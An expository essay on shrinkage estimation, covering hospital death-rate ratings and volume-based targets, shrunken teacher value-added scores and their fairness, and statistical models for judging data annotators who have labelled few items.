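George and colleagues estimated b at −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. The odds of death are therefore about 7% lower with each doubling of volume. For the same patient, the odds are about 1.6 times as high at a typical hospital with 10 patients in three years as at one with 1,000. The most elaborate version of the model adds the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, whether the hospital can perform procedures such as bypass surgery, and a term that lets the benefit of a large hospital vary with the patient's age.

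All the volume-based models predicted the last six months of deaths far better than the original model. Even the simplest assigned the actual outcomes a probability about 900 billion times as high as the original did. The ratio is this large because small improvements multiply over tens of thousands of patients. The most elaborate model did best overall, but the simplest came closest to the observed death rate at small hospitals.

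George and colleagues rated a hospital's mortality high if its 95% interval lay above the national rate, low if it lay below, and average if it included the national rate. With the original model, they rated 98.6% of hospitals average, including all 1,116 in the lowest quarter by volume. With the most elaborate model, they rated 906 of those 1,116 high. In the top quarter by volume, the number with low mortality rose from 32 to 57 and the number with high mortality fell from 20 to 4.

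The formula for the published rate also needed fixing. It calculates expected deaths for an average hospital, counting every hospital equally, although most patients go to large ones. If nine hospitals each have 10 patients and a death rate of 20%, and a tenth has 910 similar patients and a rate of 12%, the average hospital's death rate is 19.2%, but the average patient's risk is 12.7%. Even with every hospital's true rate, the formula would give the small ones (20/19.2) × 12.7%, or about 13%, and the large one 8%. George and colleagues instead predict the risk of every patient in the country as if they had all gone to the hospital in question, then average those risks. In this example, that gives the correct 20% and 12%.

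### When the amount of data predicts the true value

The hospital error is an instance of something more general. Let m be the common target, and let m(V) be the average true value among individuals whose direct estimates have variance V. Pooling moves each estimate a share 1 − w of the way to m, so the average error among those individuals is

(1 − w)(m − m(V))

If the amount of data is unrelated to the true value, m(V) equals m everywhere and the individual errors cancel out over the group. If the two are related, the errors are all in the same direction, and they are usually worst for the individuals with the least data, where w is smallest. Hospitals are not exchangeable once we know their volumes. Brown's baseball data had the same problem, since players with more at-bats tended to hit better.

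Pooling toward the wrong target can still produce better estimates than not pooling. Suppose small hospitals have true death rates that average 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the national rate is 15%. If each hospital has 20 patients, the variance of a raw rate is about 0.2 × 0.8/20, or 80 in squared percentage points, so the weight on the hospital's own record is 9/(9 + 80), about 10%. Estimates pulled toward 15% are then 4.5 points too low on average. Their mean squared error is 28, compared with 8 for a target of 20% and 80 for the raw rates. A wrong target does worse than the raw rates on average only if it misses the group's mean by more than √(9 + 80), or 9.4 points. The national target would therefore pass a test that only compares pooled estimates with raw ones.

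George and colleagues argue that shrinkage can do harm, contrary to common belief. They point out that Stein's theorem, which may seem to support that belief, covers only a very special situation.

Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studies the same failure in economics. Standard methods assume *precision independence*, meaning that the true values are unrelated to the standard errors of their estimates. Chen argues that this assumption is often doubtful in theory and inconsistent with the data. One application is the search for American neighbourhoods where children from poor families go on to do well. Estimates of how these children fare are more precise in neighbourhoods with many poor families. If those neighbourhoods also tend to offer worse prospects, neighbourhoods with few poor families will tend to have noisier estimates and better true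 values, and a common target will pull their estimates down too far.

Chen's solution, called CLOSE, lets both the target and the spread depend on the standard error s:

true value = m(s) + a(s)·z

Here z follows the same distribution for everyone, and the method estimates the functions m and a from the data. When z is normal with variance 1, the estimate is the usual weighted average, with m(s) as the target and a(s)² in place of A. The hospital model with a flexible curve has the same form but uses volume instead of the standard error. In that model, the variance of the hospital effects halves with roughly every 620 additional patients, so small hospitals are worse on average and also differ more from one another. A method that changed only the target would shrink their estimates too much.

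### Reasons for leaving volume out

Nobody in the dispute seriously denied that volume predicts deaths. In *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions*, Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010) found lower death rates at busier hospitals for heart attack, across 734,972 stays, and also for heart failure and pneumonia. Sharon-Lise Normand then served on a committee of six statisticians that CMS funded to review its method. Their white paper, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), concludes that the agency's general approach was effective, but makes it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on hospital characteristics.

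The committee was much more cautious about volume than about other characteristics. Treating more patients may improve a hospital's care through practice, but volume may also be a result of the quality CMS is trying to measure, for instance if good hospitals attract more patients. Low volume may also indicate that the risk factors do not fully capture how sick a hospital's patients are. The committee therefore preferred to start with other characteristics, for example by setting separate targets for small rural, large rural, small urban and large urban hospitals. It thought volume from an earlier period would probably cause no problem and was worth exploring.

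If good results attract patients, volume is still evidence of quality, and a patient choosing a hospital does not need to know which caused the other. George and colleagues also found a strong association between deaths and the number of beds a hospital had in 2008, before any of the deaths in their data. Unrecorded illness is a more serious objection. If it explains part of the gap, a volume-based target penalizes small hospitals for taking sicker patients and steers people away from them for no good reason. Using beds instead of volume does not resolve this, since hospitals with fewer beds might also have sicker patients.

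Another objection concerns the purpose of the ratings. CMS had asked the committee how a hospital's death rate compares with the rate expected nationally for similar patients. Ash and colleagues distinguish this from the question of which hospital a patient should choose. Suppose one hospital treats easy cases and loses the expected 6% of them, while another treats very sick patients and loses the expected 16%. Both get a ratio of 1, although one might be much better than the other for a particular patient. The committee thought it unfortunate that a website built to answer CMS's question was called Hospital Compare.

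But that distinction does not justify a national target. Including volume in the expected number of deaths would be a mistake, because it would excuse small hospitals' extra deaths by holding them to a lower standard. Using it in the target leaves the national standard alone and changes only the best guess about a hospital with little data. The white paper rules out hospital characteristics for the standard but urges CMS to consider them seriously for the target, with further study before any decision.

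### A test on heart valve surgery

In *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association* (2020), Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues tested the committee's idea on data from 115,084 Medicare patients who had an aortic valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. They calculated each hospital's death rate first with a national target and then with a target based on volume, and converted both sets of rates into ratings of one to five stars. For three volume groups, the table compares actual deaths with the median hospital's ratio under the national target. A ratio of 1 means as many deaths as expected for the patients' condition.

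| Patients at the hospital | Observed/expected deaths, whole group | Median hospital's ratio, national target |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

With volume-based targets, the median ratios no longer differed significantly from the observed ones. Of the 93 hospitals with fewer than 25 patients that had three stars under the national target, 43 fell to two stars and 13 to one with the new targets.

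Glance and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the standard method does not distort the star ratings of hospitals with more than 25 cases, the minimum for CMS to publish a result. They found that the two sets of ratings differed 29% of the time for the smallest hospitals and between 9% and 11% of the time for the rest. The cutoff is a real defence of the agency. It would also exclude all 747 hospitals in George and colleagues' comparison from publication, since none had more than 23 patients.

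The conclusion is still too favorable. Hospitals with 25 to 49 patients had 37% more deaths than expected, and the national target made the typical one look slightly better than average. The star ratings obscured much of this because the algorithm sorts hospitals into five groups relative to one another, separately for each set of estimates. A hospital can therefore keep its stars while its estimated death rate rises a lot. The study's figure of 14.3% for overall disagreement also seems too low. Of the 319 hospitals with three stars under the national target, 56 lost at least one star and 131 gained one, and those 187 alone are 16% of all the hospitals.

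When Glance and colleagues classified hospitals by whether their intervals excluded the national rate, as Medicare also does, the choice of target made little difference. They rated 99.1% of hospitals average with the national target and 98.7% with the volume-based one. George and colleagues, by contrast, rated 906 small hospitals as having high mortality. The two studies differed in the treatments and in how they calculated intervals, so a hospital's label can depend as much on the interval as on the target.

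CMS had not adopted the idea by then. Glance and colleagues knew of no measure with volume-based targets submitted to the National Quality Forum, which reviewed quality measures for endorsement. Medicare replaced Hospital Compare with a broader site, Care Compare, in 2020. The Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History* lists refinements to two measures based on insurance claims for 2026, and changes to the death-rate measures for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease and bypass surgery for 2027. The entries do not describe the shrinkage target, so it is unclear whether the revised heart attack measure still pulls small hospitals toward the national average.

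### Good small hospitals

A volume-based target makes estimates less accurate for the small hospitals with the lowest death rates. In the invented group with an average death rate of 20%, suppose one hospital's true rate is 15%. With the national target, its estimate is right on average. With the volume-based target, its estimate is 4.5 points too high on average, and the mean squared error rises from about 1 to 21. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, a fifth of the small hospitals have rates below 17.5%, which is closer to the national rate than to their own group's, and the new target makes their estimates less accurate. The other four fifths get more accurate estimates, which is why the average error falls so much.

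The good hospital cannot easily show that it is good. Its own record would need about 180 patients to count for half of the estimate, which would take 27 years at 20 patients every three years. Better statistical methods can only partly solve this problem. *Quality of Quality Measurement* (Glance, Li and Dick, 2016) reports simulations in which the share of bad hospitals that a rating identified, and the share of flagged hospitals that were not bad, varied widely with the number of cases.

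George and colleagues acknowledge the unfairness and suggest publishing the uncertainty along with each rate, so that readers can see when a small hospital might plausibly be excellent. But in their own classification, the interval for a hospital with three patients comes almost entirely from the records of other small hospitals, and it can exclude the national rate before the hospital has treated enough patients to show how well it performs. Readers would need to see the hospital's own numbers of patients and deaths beside the interval to know how little the result depends on that hospital's record.

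Glance and colleagues think CMS should publish results even for the smallest hospitals when an operation is especially risky there, while accepting that some good ones will get bad ratings. This seems reasonable for patients, since those who have a choice lose little by avoiding a good small hospital for an equally good large one, but those who trust a bad hospital's reassuringly average rating may die. The policy is harder to defend when the same estimates affect a hospital's income, as they do in some of Medicare's payment programmes.

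More information about the hospitals would help both groups. In George and colleagues' most elaborate model, hospitals with more nurses per bed had lower predicted death rates, so the model pulls a well-staffed small hospital's estimate toward a lower rate than a badly staffed one's. The researchers suggest looking for other characteristics that distinguish the better small hospitals, such as how they are managed, and think that volume might then matter much less. If a hospital is good for reasons nobody has recorded, the model would still pull its estimate toward the rate predicted for hospitals with similar recorded characteristics.

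## Teachers judged by their pupils' test scores

Patients mostly need a hospital's estimated death rate as a forecast. School districts, however, have used teachers' scores to set pay and dismiss teachers, so the scores have to be fair to teachers as well as accurate. Washington, DC, dismissed 241 teachers in 2010 on the basis of performance measures (Mehta, 2019, *Measuring quality for use in incentive schemes*).

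### Value-added scores

A *value-added* score estimates how much a teacher raises pupils' test results. A model uses each pupil's earlier results and background, such as poverty or limited English, to predict the result they would get with an average teacher. The teacher's raw score is the average gap between actual and predicted results, usually measured in standard deviations of pupils' results. A score of +0.2 means the teacher's pupils scored, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above their predictions.

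Districts commonly multiply a teacher's raw score by its *reliability*, which shrinks it toward zero, the score of an average teacher. Reliability is the weight A/(A + V) from partial pooling, where V is now the variance of individual pupils' results around their predictions, divided by the number of pupils. Mehta takes typical values from earlier research, 0.046 for A and 0.953 for the variance of pupils' results. With these values, reliability is about 0.52 for a class of 22.5 pupils, the average in his Los Angeles data. It is 0.4 for a teacher with 14 pupils and reaches 0.8 at 83 pupils. Mehta also reviewed American bonus schemes and found that almost 90% of those using value-added scores shrank them.

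Shrinking makes the score a better forecast. Many teachers with a raw score of +0.3 and a reliability of 0.4 were partly lucky, and their next classes should beat the predictions by only 0.12 on average. A score has no *forecast bias* if a difference of 0.1 between two teachers' scores predicts a difference of 0.1 in their effect on pupils. Mehta cites work by the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff as evidence that value-added models are fairly good in this respect. When teachers joined or left a school, the economists compared the change in its average value-added with the change in test results from one year's pupils to the next. They found little forecast bias. Pupils of teachers with high scores also went to college more often and earned more as adults. The models remain controversial, and the three have exchanged published replies with another economist, Jesse Rothstein.

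Schools may not assign pupils to teachers at random, which is a problem for models that do the shrinking inside the regression by treating teachers' effects as random draws unrelated to their pupils' characteristics. If the best teachers tend to get better-off pupils, such a model attributes part of the teachers' contribution to the pupils' background. The hospital model similarly attributed small hospitals' extra deaths to older and sicker patients. Guarino, Maxfield and colleagues (2015), in *An Evaluation of Empirical Bayes's Estimation of Value-Added Teacher Performance Measures*, used simulated and real data to test how well shrunken estimates rank teachers. The estimates ranked teachers well under random assignment but less well without it, and the shrinking itself did little to improve the ranking. A common precaution is to estimate a separate effect for each teacher first and shrink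 it afterwards.

Stacy, Guarino and colleagues, in *Does the Precision and Stability of Value-Added Estimates of Teacher Performance Depend*, found that the stability of teachers' one-year scores can also vary greatly with their pupils' earlier achievement, race and socio-economic status. Test results are harder to predict for low-achieving pupils and those who get free school lunches, so their teachers' scores are noisier and shrink more toward the average.

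In Washington, shrinkage hardly affected which teachers faced consequences. Among 479 maths teachers in 2011–12, it did not significantly change the chance that teachers of hard-to-predict pupils would score beyond the thresholds, relative to other teachers. But there was little shrinkage, because the average reliability for elementary teachers was 0.85 and the district did not score anyone with fewer than 15 pupils.

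### When the higher score ranks lower

Suppose Ann has a raw score of +0.3 with a reliability of 0.4, and Ben has +0.2 with a reliability of 0.8. Shrinkage multiplies each score by its reliability, giving Ann 0.12 and Ben 0.16, so Ben now ranks above her. Teachers with equal reliability keep their order, because shrinkage multiplies their scores by the same number.

Ben's lead is weak evidence that he is the better teacher. If true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, close to Mehta's figure, the probability that he is better is only 59%. Ann is more likely to be outstanding, because much less is known about her. About 7% of all teachers have a true quality above +0.3, and the probability is 12% for Ann and 6% for Ben. A head teacher who can keep only one should keep Ben, who has the higher expected quality, but a committee awarding a prize for outstanding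 teaching should choose Ann. The shrunken scores are the best estimates for both teachers by squared error, but ranking teachers by those scores is not always the best way to choose between them.

Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, treat ranking and selection as problems in their own right, partly because of Chetty's work on teachers. They look for rules that perform well over the whole set of decisions. They also estimate the distribution of true quality from the data without assuming a bell curve. The shape of that distribution matters for prizes and dismissals because Ann's 12% depends on how many outstanding teachers there are.

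Another option is to leave people unranked when the data are too weak to order them. Suppose that putting a pair in the wrong order costs 1 and putting it in the right order gains λ. Ranking one above the other is then worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds 1/(1 + λ). *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) uses a trade-off of this kind to grade American companies on discrimination in hiring. It sets λ to 0.25, which requires 80% confidence for a single pair, and the companies fall into just three grades. With the same λ, Ann and Ben would share a grade, because the probability of ordering them correctly is only 59%.

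Kline has also cautioned against focusing on rankings without considering absolute standards of conduct. This caution applies to schools too, since a rule that dismisses the bottom 5% of teachers will dismiss the same share in an excellent district as in a poor one.

### Equal performance and unequal treatment

Suppose a district dismisses teachers whose shrunken score is below −0.15, and two teachers both have a raw score of −0.3. The first has a reliability of 0.4, so her score shrinks to −0.12 and she keeps her job. The second has a reliability of 0.8, so her score shrinks only to −0.24 and she loses hers. Their pupils fell equally far short of the predictions. The second teacher's score shrank less because she had taught more pupils, and she could reasonably object to that counting against her.

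Her complaint rests on the principle that equal performance should earn equal expected reward. Raw scores satisfy this principle when rewards are proportional to the score. If a district pays $10,000 per point, two teachers with a true quality of +0.2 can each expect $2,000, however many pupils they have. With shrunken scores, the teacher with a reliability of 0.4 can expect $800 and the one with 0.8 can expect $1,600. The first teacher would also get half as much as the second for the same improvement in teaching.

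The usual reply is that judging teachers by raw scores rewards or punishes them for luck. The *Statement on NYC Teacher Value Added Model* (2011) defends New York City's use of shrinkage on the ground that it reduces the impact of chance, which inevitably overstates some teachers' effectiveness and understates others'. The research firm Mathematica used shrinkage when it rated schools and teachers for a consortium of over 140 charter schools, so that schools and teachers with few pupils would not crowd the top and bottom of the list.

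Shrinkage can overcorrect for this, taking teachers with few pupils from overrepresented among the high scorers to almost absent. With the figures used for Ann and Ben, about 7% of teachers at either reliability are truly above +0.3. Among teachers with few pupils, whose scores have a reliability of 0.4, 17% have raw scores above that line but fewer than 1% have shrunken scores above it. Among those with a reliability of 0.8, the shares are 9% and about 5%.

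With the same figures, the next table gives the chance that a teacher falls below a cutoff of −0.15.

| Teacher | Reliability | Raw score | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (true quality 0) | 0.4 | 27% | 6% |
| Average (true quality 0) | 0.8 | 7% | 3% |
| Weak (true quality −0.2) | 0.4 | 58% | 24% |
| Weak (true quality −0.2) | 0.8 | 69% | 55% |

If the district uses raw scores, an average teacher with few pupils is four times as likely to be dismissed as an average teacher with many, because a noisier score is more likely to fall below the cutoff by chance. Shrinkage greatly reduces that risk, but a weak teacher with few pupils is then less than half as likely to be dismissed as an equally weak colleague with many.

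The two sides disagree because they hold different things fixed and define loss differently. Those who want equal expected rewards hold a teacher's true quality fixed and ask how a teacher of that quality fares on average over repeated samples. They will accept a lot of variance to avoid any bias. Defenders of shrinkage hold the score fixed and ask what is probably true of the teachers who got it. They want to minimize the squared error, or the harm from wrong decisions, averaged over all teachers.

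The second approach gives a definite rule for dismissals. Of the two teachers with a raw score of −0.3, the one with a reliability of 0.4 has a 42% chance of truly being below −0.15, and the other has an 84% chance. If wrongly dismissing a teacher is as bad as wrongly keeping one, the district should dismiss anyone whose chance is above 50%, which is the same as applying the cutoff to shrunken scores. If a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad, the chance has to exceed 90%, so the district should keep both teachers.

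The case for equal expected rewards is strongest for an annual bonus, since good and bad luck can even out over a career. Luck has no chance to even out for a teacher who is dismissed, so shrinkage is easier to defend for dismissal decisions. But it harms the pupils of weak teachers who keep their jobs because their records are too short to show that they are weak.

### Bonuses, cutoffs and effort

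Mehta argues that shrinkage often doesn't improve an administrator's decisions, even though it lowers the mean squared error. If all classes are the same size, shrinkage multiplies every score by the same factor, and the administrator can adjust the cutoff to match. With a reliability of 0.5, for example, a cutoff of −0.3 on raw scores selects the same teachers as a cutoff of −0.15 on shrunken scores.

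Shrinkage makes the best and worst teachers harder to identify if their classes are small. Mehta tested whether these teachers do have smaller classes, using 36,125 records of value-added estimates that the *Los Angeles Times* had published for teachers of third to fifth grade. Small classes produce extreme raw scores by chance, so he corrected for that. In reading, the corrected results imply an average class of nearly 23 pupils for teachers of average quality and about 20 for teachers two standard deviations above or below average. In maths, the relationship between class size and teacher quality was negligible.

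For reading, he calculated the best cutoff for each kind of score. Shrunken scores led to 9.5% more classification mistakes than raw scores in identifying the worst 1% of teachers, and 7.3% more in identifying the best 1%. The difference nearly disappeared for cutoffs close to the average.

These percentages depend heavily on how mistakes are weighted. Mehta's main calculation gives equal weight to the error rate among teachers below the line and the error rate among those above it, so in a district of 30,000 teachers, the 300 worst count as much as the other 29,700. With his variances and classes of 22.5 pupils, the best cutoff under this weighting would flag more than 4,500 adequate teachers to catch about 270 of the worst 300. No district would dismiss teachers on those terms. A district that counted each misclassified teacher equally would do better to dismiss nobody, which would cause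 only 300 mistakes. Mehta finds similar results for a wide range of other weights, but notes that extreme ones can change the answer. Counting teachers equally is extreme in this sense, because it puts 99% of the weight on the error rate among adequate teachers.

He also claims that shrinkage would not help the administrator even if class size were unrelated to quality. That follows if all classes are the same size, but not if sizes vary by chance. Suppose a district wants to replace every teacher whose expected quality is below −0.15. If class size reveals nothing about quality, the shrunken score is the expected quality, so a single cutoff of −0.15 on shrunken scores identifies exactly these teachers. No single cutoff on raw scores can do this, because the cutoff would have to be −0.375 for scores with a reliability of 0.4 and about −0.19 for scores with a reliability of 0.8.

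In Mehta's other models, the choice between raw and shrunken scores matters much less. In one, an administrator replaces teachers who seem too weak to keep, and each replacement has a cost. Raw scores are worth 0.5% more than shrunken ones in this model, or 0.8% more when the replacement cost is higher.

In the other model, teachers choose how hard to work and are paid a fixed salary plus a share of their measured output. Noise makes that pay risky, so the best share falls as noise rises. Mehta treats shrinkage as adding 3.2% to the variance of the noise, given the Los Angeles pattern in reading. The best share then falls from 45.4% to 44.6%, and teachers produce 1.75% more with raw scores than with shrunken ones. The estimate of how teachers respond to bonuses comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

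An administrator could avoid much of the problem by taking class size into account directly, as the volume-based targets do for hospitals. Mehta agrees that, for a given set of classes, the extra information could only help, but warns that using it would tempt people to manipulate class sizes. None of the schemes he reviewed took class size into account directly.

More data would narrow the gap between the two ideas of fairness, because raw and shrunken scores converge as reliability rises. Wisconsin's education department combines up to three years of results in its value-added scores for schools and districts, most recently for 2022–23 to 2024–25. For a teacher whose quality stays the same, three years of equally large classes would raise reliability from 0.4 to 0.67, and a raw score of +0.3 would shrink to 0.2 instead of 0.12. But a district that waits for three years of data cannot act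 quickly on a very weak new teacher.

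## Judging annotators who have labelled only a few items

*Annotators* label data for AI systems, for example by marking posts as hateful or harmless, or by choosing the better of two search results. Unlike the tests used to score teachers, their work may have no known right answers. If so, developers have to judge whom to trust from the labels alone. Several annotators usually label each item, because any one of them may be careless or mistaken, but many annotators label only a few items. In Phrase Detectives, a linguistic dataset produced by players of an online game, half of the 294 annotators labelled 13 items or fewer, while the busiest labelled 3,395.

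### Error tables without an answer key

The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene on errors in patients' records. Their model gives each annotator an *error table*, which lists how often that annotator gives each label when the true label is, say, "hateful" and how often when it is "harmless". The tables would reveal the true labels, and the true labels would reveal the tables, so the method alternates between them:

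1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with it to fill in the error tables.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose Ada flags 90% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones, while Bo and Cy each flag 60% and 40%. Ada flags a post and the other two do not. If half of all posts are hateful, the odds that this post is hateful are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1. The model therefore gives an 80% probability that the post is hateful, whereas a majority vote would label it harmless.

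The method assumes that every item has one true label and that annotators make mistakes independently. Under those assumptions, agreement among annotators is evidence that they are right.

With J possible labels, a full table has J² entries, too many to fill from a short record. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, describe simpler models. One uses a single accuracy figure for each annotator, and another uses a separate accuracy for each true label. MACE, a popular model, uses J + 1 numbers to describe how likely an annotator is to give the true label and how their answers are usually distributed the rest of the time. Simpson and Gurevych suggest that simpler models may work better when annotators have few labels. But a single accuracy figure can be misleading, because if 90% of posts are harmless, someone who answers "harmless" without reading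 them is 90% accurate.

Even a single accuracy rate is hard to estimate from three labels. An annotator who got all three right would have a direct estimate of 100%, and the model would then always use her labels. Partial pooling avoids this by combining her results with the average for all annotators. If that average is 80% and counts for as much as ten labels, her estimate is (8 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 85%. An annotator who got all three wrong would have an estimate of 62%.

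### Comparing degrees of pooling

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models on four datasets that also had expert labels. Three came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with ten labels per item, and the fourth was Phrase Detectives. The models ranged from complete pooling, with one error table for everybody, to a separate table for each annotator. The hierarchical version of Dawid and Skene's model falls between these extremes and pulls each annotator's table toward the population average.

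The choice hardly affected the final labels on two of the small datasets. The table shows the other two, including one on *entailment*, in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. The last column gives the correlation between annotators' estimated and actual accuracy.

| Model | Entailment: correct labels | Phrase Detectives: correct labels | Phrase Detectives: correlation for annotators |
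|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% | 0.77 |
| One table for everybody | 89% | 87% | 0.75 |
| Separate tables (Dawid–Skene) | 92% | 94% | 0.88 |
| MACE | 93% | 93% | 0.86 |
| Partial pooling | 93% | 89% | 0.76 |

Partial pooling predicted held-back labels best on two of the three Mechanical Turk datasets and almost tied for best on the other. Separate tables did worst on the smallest dataset, where 34 annotators had chosen between word senses. Nearly all of them were over 95% accurate, so their individual tables mostly recorded noise. Partial pooling gave each item's held-back labels a probability about 1.75 times as high as separate tables did on this dataset.

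Phrase Detectives has the shortest records, so pooling should have helped most there. Paun and colleagues attribute its poor result to the mix of players. A few very good players produced most of the labels and many much weaker ones produced the rest, but the hierarchical model assumes a single population. The same problem arose when Brown pooled pitchers with other baseball players, and when Medicare pooled small hospitals with large ones. The model pulls its estimate for a good player with a short record toward the weaker players, while the busiest players have enough data to limit this effect. The results for 19 players known to be good fit this account: the correlation between their estimated and actual accuracy fell from 0.99 with separate tables to 0.91 with partial pooling. Paun and colleagues suggest modelling the population with two peaks instead of one, but did not test this.

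Their prediction test could not show whether pooling helps the annotators with the least data. For Phrase Detectives, it left out everyone with fewer than five labels, at least a quarter of the players.

Careless players did surprisingly little damage. Seven had confessed to spamming, and they almost always chose "discourse new", the label for something the text has not mentioned before. This label is so common that the typical spammer was right 55% of the time. A full error table records that such a player gives the same answer whatever the truth, so the answer cancels out of the odds, whereas a majority vote would count it in full.

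### Borrowing from annotators with similar errors

If annotators fall into types, the error estimates for someone who has labelled only a few items could draw on others of the same type instead of on everybody. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which each type, called a *community*, has its own error table, and each member's table is a slightly altered copy of it. The model estimates the communities, their members and the true labels together, and uses the number of communities that best explains the data. Moreno, Artés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2015) also infer groups jointly with the true labels.

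Venanzi and colleagues tested the model on four datasets with 1.37 million labels from 3,948 workers. With few labels, it beat the next best method by at most 8.4%, 7.5%, 3.9% and 2.7% on the four datasets. They report an average gain of 8%, but these maximum gains average 5.6%. Each method also chose which items to have labelled next, so some of the gain may come from better choices of items.

When the models used all the labels for items with a known answer, the model with communities lost its overall advantage. A similar model without communities was more accurate on two datasets and less accurate on the other two, with differences of two to eight items. Adding communities improved accuracy most on a set of tweets about the weather, where workers had labelled fewer than four such items each.

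This model lets individuals differ only slightly from their community. Venanzi and colleagues set the spread of individual deviations so low that, in a task with two labels and a community that is right 80% of the time, a member would have to judge roughly 300 items with a given true label before their own record counted for half of the estimate. This is close to complete pooling within communities, so a worker placed in the wrong one would stay misjudged for a long time.

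The communities need careful interpretation. In one dataset, workers said which of two pages of search results they preferred, or that they had no preference. The model put 47% of them in a "biased" community that usually picked a side and 34% in another "biased" community that usually stated no preference. Only 19% were accurate or mostly accurate when compared with trained editors. Because the question was about preferences, many of the workers counted as biased may have wanted different things from a search engine than the editors did.

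### Clustering annotators by agreement

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cluster annotators to keep their differences of opinion. For each pair of annotators, their method takes the items both have labelled and computes *Cohen's kappa*, the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

For items with several labels at once, it instead uses the overlap between the two sets of labels. An algorithm then sorts the annotators into three or five clusters, and each cluster labels an item by majority vote. A language model learns to predict each cluster's labels, and a majority vote among these predictions decides the final label.

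The test covered 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In 25 of the datasets, the same few people had labelled everything and each formed a cluster alone, so the evidence for clustering comes from the other 15. In 13 of those, the best of three training methods applied to clusters beat the best of the same three applied to individuals. One reason is that some annotators label few items. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels but another supplied only 676, too few to train a good model.

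The best clustered method also beat training on majority labels in all 15 datasets, but three of those wins mean little because the majority-label model had apparently learned nothing. Each score is an average across labels of F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, 66% of the tweets are neutral, and a model that always answered "neutral" would score 26.5. The majority-label model scored exactly 26.5, against 66.3 for the best clustered method. The majority-label scores for Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech also match those of a model that always gives the most common label. On the other 12 datasets, the best clustered method led by 1 to 21 points.

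A more basic problem is that Belay and colleagues score every method against the majority label. Suppose one cluster recognizes a coded insult that the other two miss. That cluster loses the final vote 2 to 1, and if the system gave the minority's answer anyway, the test would count it as a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that clustering can help predict the majority's view, but it cannot show that clustering preserves minority views. Clusters also get equal votes whatever their size, so two clusters of one person each could outvote a cluster of seven. Belay and colleagues do recommend trying other final evaluations, such as the full spread of annotators' labels.

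The number of clusters depends on how many people labelled each item and on the computation required, not on how many distinct points of view the annotators hold. The 82 annotators of an English emotion dataset were divided into three clusters, and so were the 11 for Nigerian Pidgin. One of the Pidgin clusters had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training items, so its members' views were missing for most items.

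### Placing someone with five shared items

Clustering by agreement is least reliable for annotators who have labelled only a few items, and they are the ones who most need to borrow data from others. Suppose two annotators belong in the same cluster if they would agree on 80% of all items, and in different clusters if they would agree on only half. A pair has labelled five of the same items, and the rule clusters them together if they agree on at least four. The rule can separate two annotators who belong together or join two who don't. The table gives the chance of each mistake, along with the best cutoffs for pairs that share more items.

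| Shared items | Agreements required | Similar pair wrongly separated | Dissimilar pair wrongly joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 6% |
| 50 | 34 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In the two-cluster example at the start, pooling within clusters lost its advantage once about 6% of members were in the wrong cluster. Comparing two annotators is not the same task as sorting all of them into clusters, and an algorithm that combines many comparisons will make fewer mistakes than a single comparison. But many pairs may share fewer than five items. If players of Phrase Detectives had chosen items at random, two with 13 labels each would share 0.03 items on average. Each would share seven or eight with the busiest player, so their cluster assignments would depend largely on a few prolific people. Belay and colleagues leave the handling of annotators with no items in common as an open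 problem.

Kappa can also fail when two annotators have labelled only a few of the same items. If 90% of posts are harmless, two annotators who always agree and share five posts have a 59% chance of marking all five harmless. Observed and chance agreement are then both 100%, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

Community models don't need annotators to have labelled the same items, because they compare each annotator with the inferred true labels. They can also leave community membership uncertain. If similar and dissimilar pairs are equally common, a pair that agrees on four items out of five is 72% likely to be similar. A model that accounts for this uncertainty would predict 72% agreement on future items, slightly below the 80% expected of a similar pair. This limits the damage from a wrong guess, but five items still give very little information about what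 kind of annotator someone is.

### Dissenters scored as careless

More data does not help when a model counts disagreement as error. For example, a careful annotator from a minority group might see 30% of posts differently from the majority, while a careless annotator from the majority guesses on 40% of them. With two possible labels, the careless annotator is wrong on 20%. If the inferred truth follows the majority, the minority annotator looks 70% accurate and the careless one 80%. If the model gives each annotator a single accuracy a, a label shifts the log-odds by ln(a/(1 − a)), so the minority annotator's labels get only about 60% of the weight of the careless annotator's. The inferred truth then moves further from the minority's view, which lowers the minority annotator's estimated accuracy again.

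*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each, and varied how often the two groups truly disagreed. Majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model, MACE and two related methods all recovered the majority's opinions well but did worse on the minority's as disagreement increased. MACE's estimates of how careful each annotator was had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values. The paper's own model, which allows each group to have a different true label, reached 0.81.

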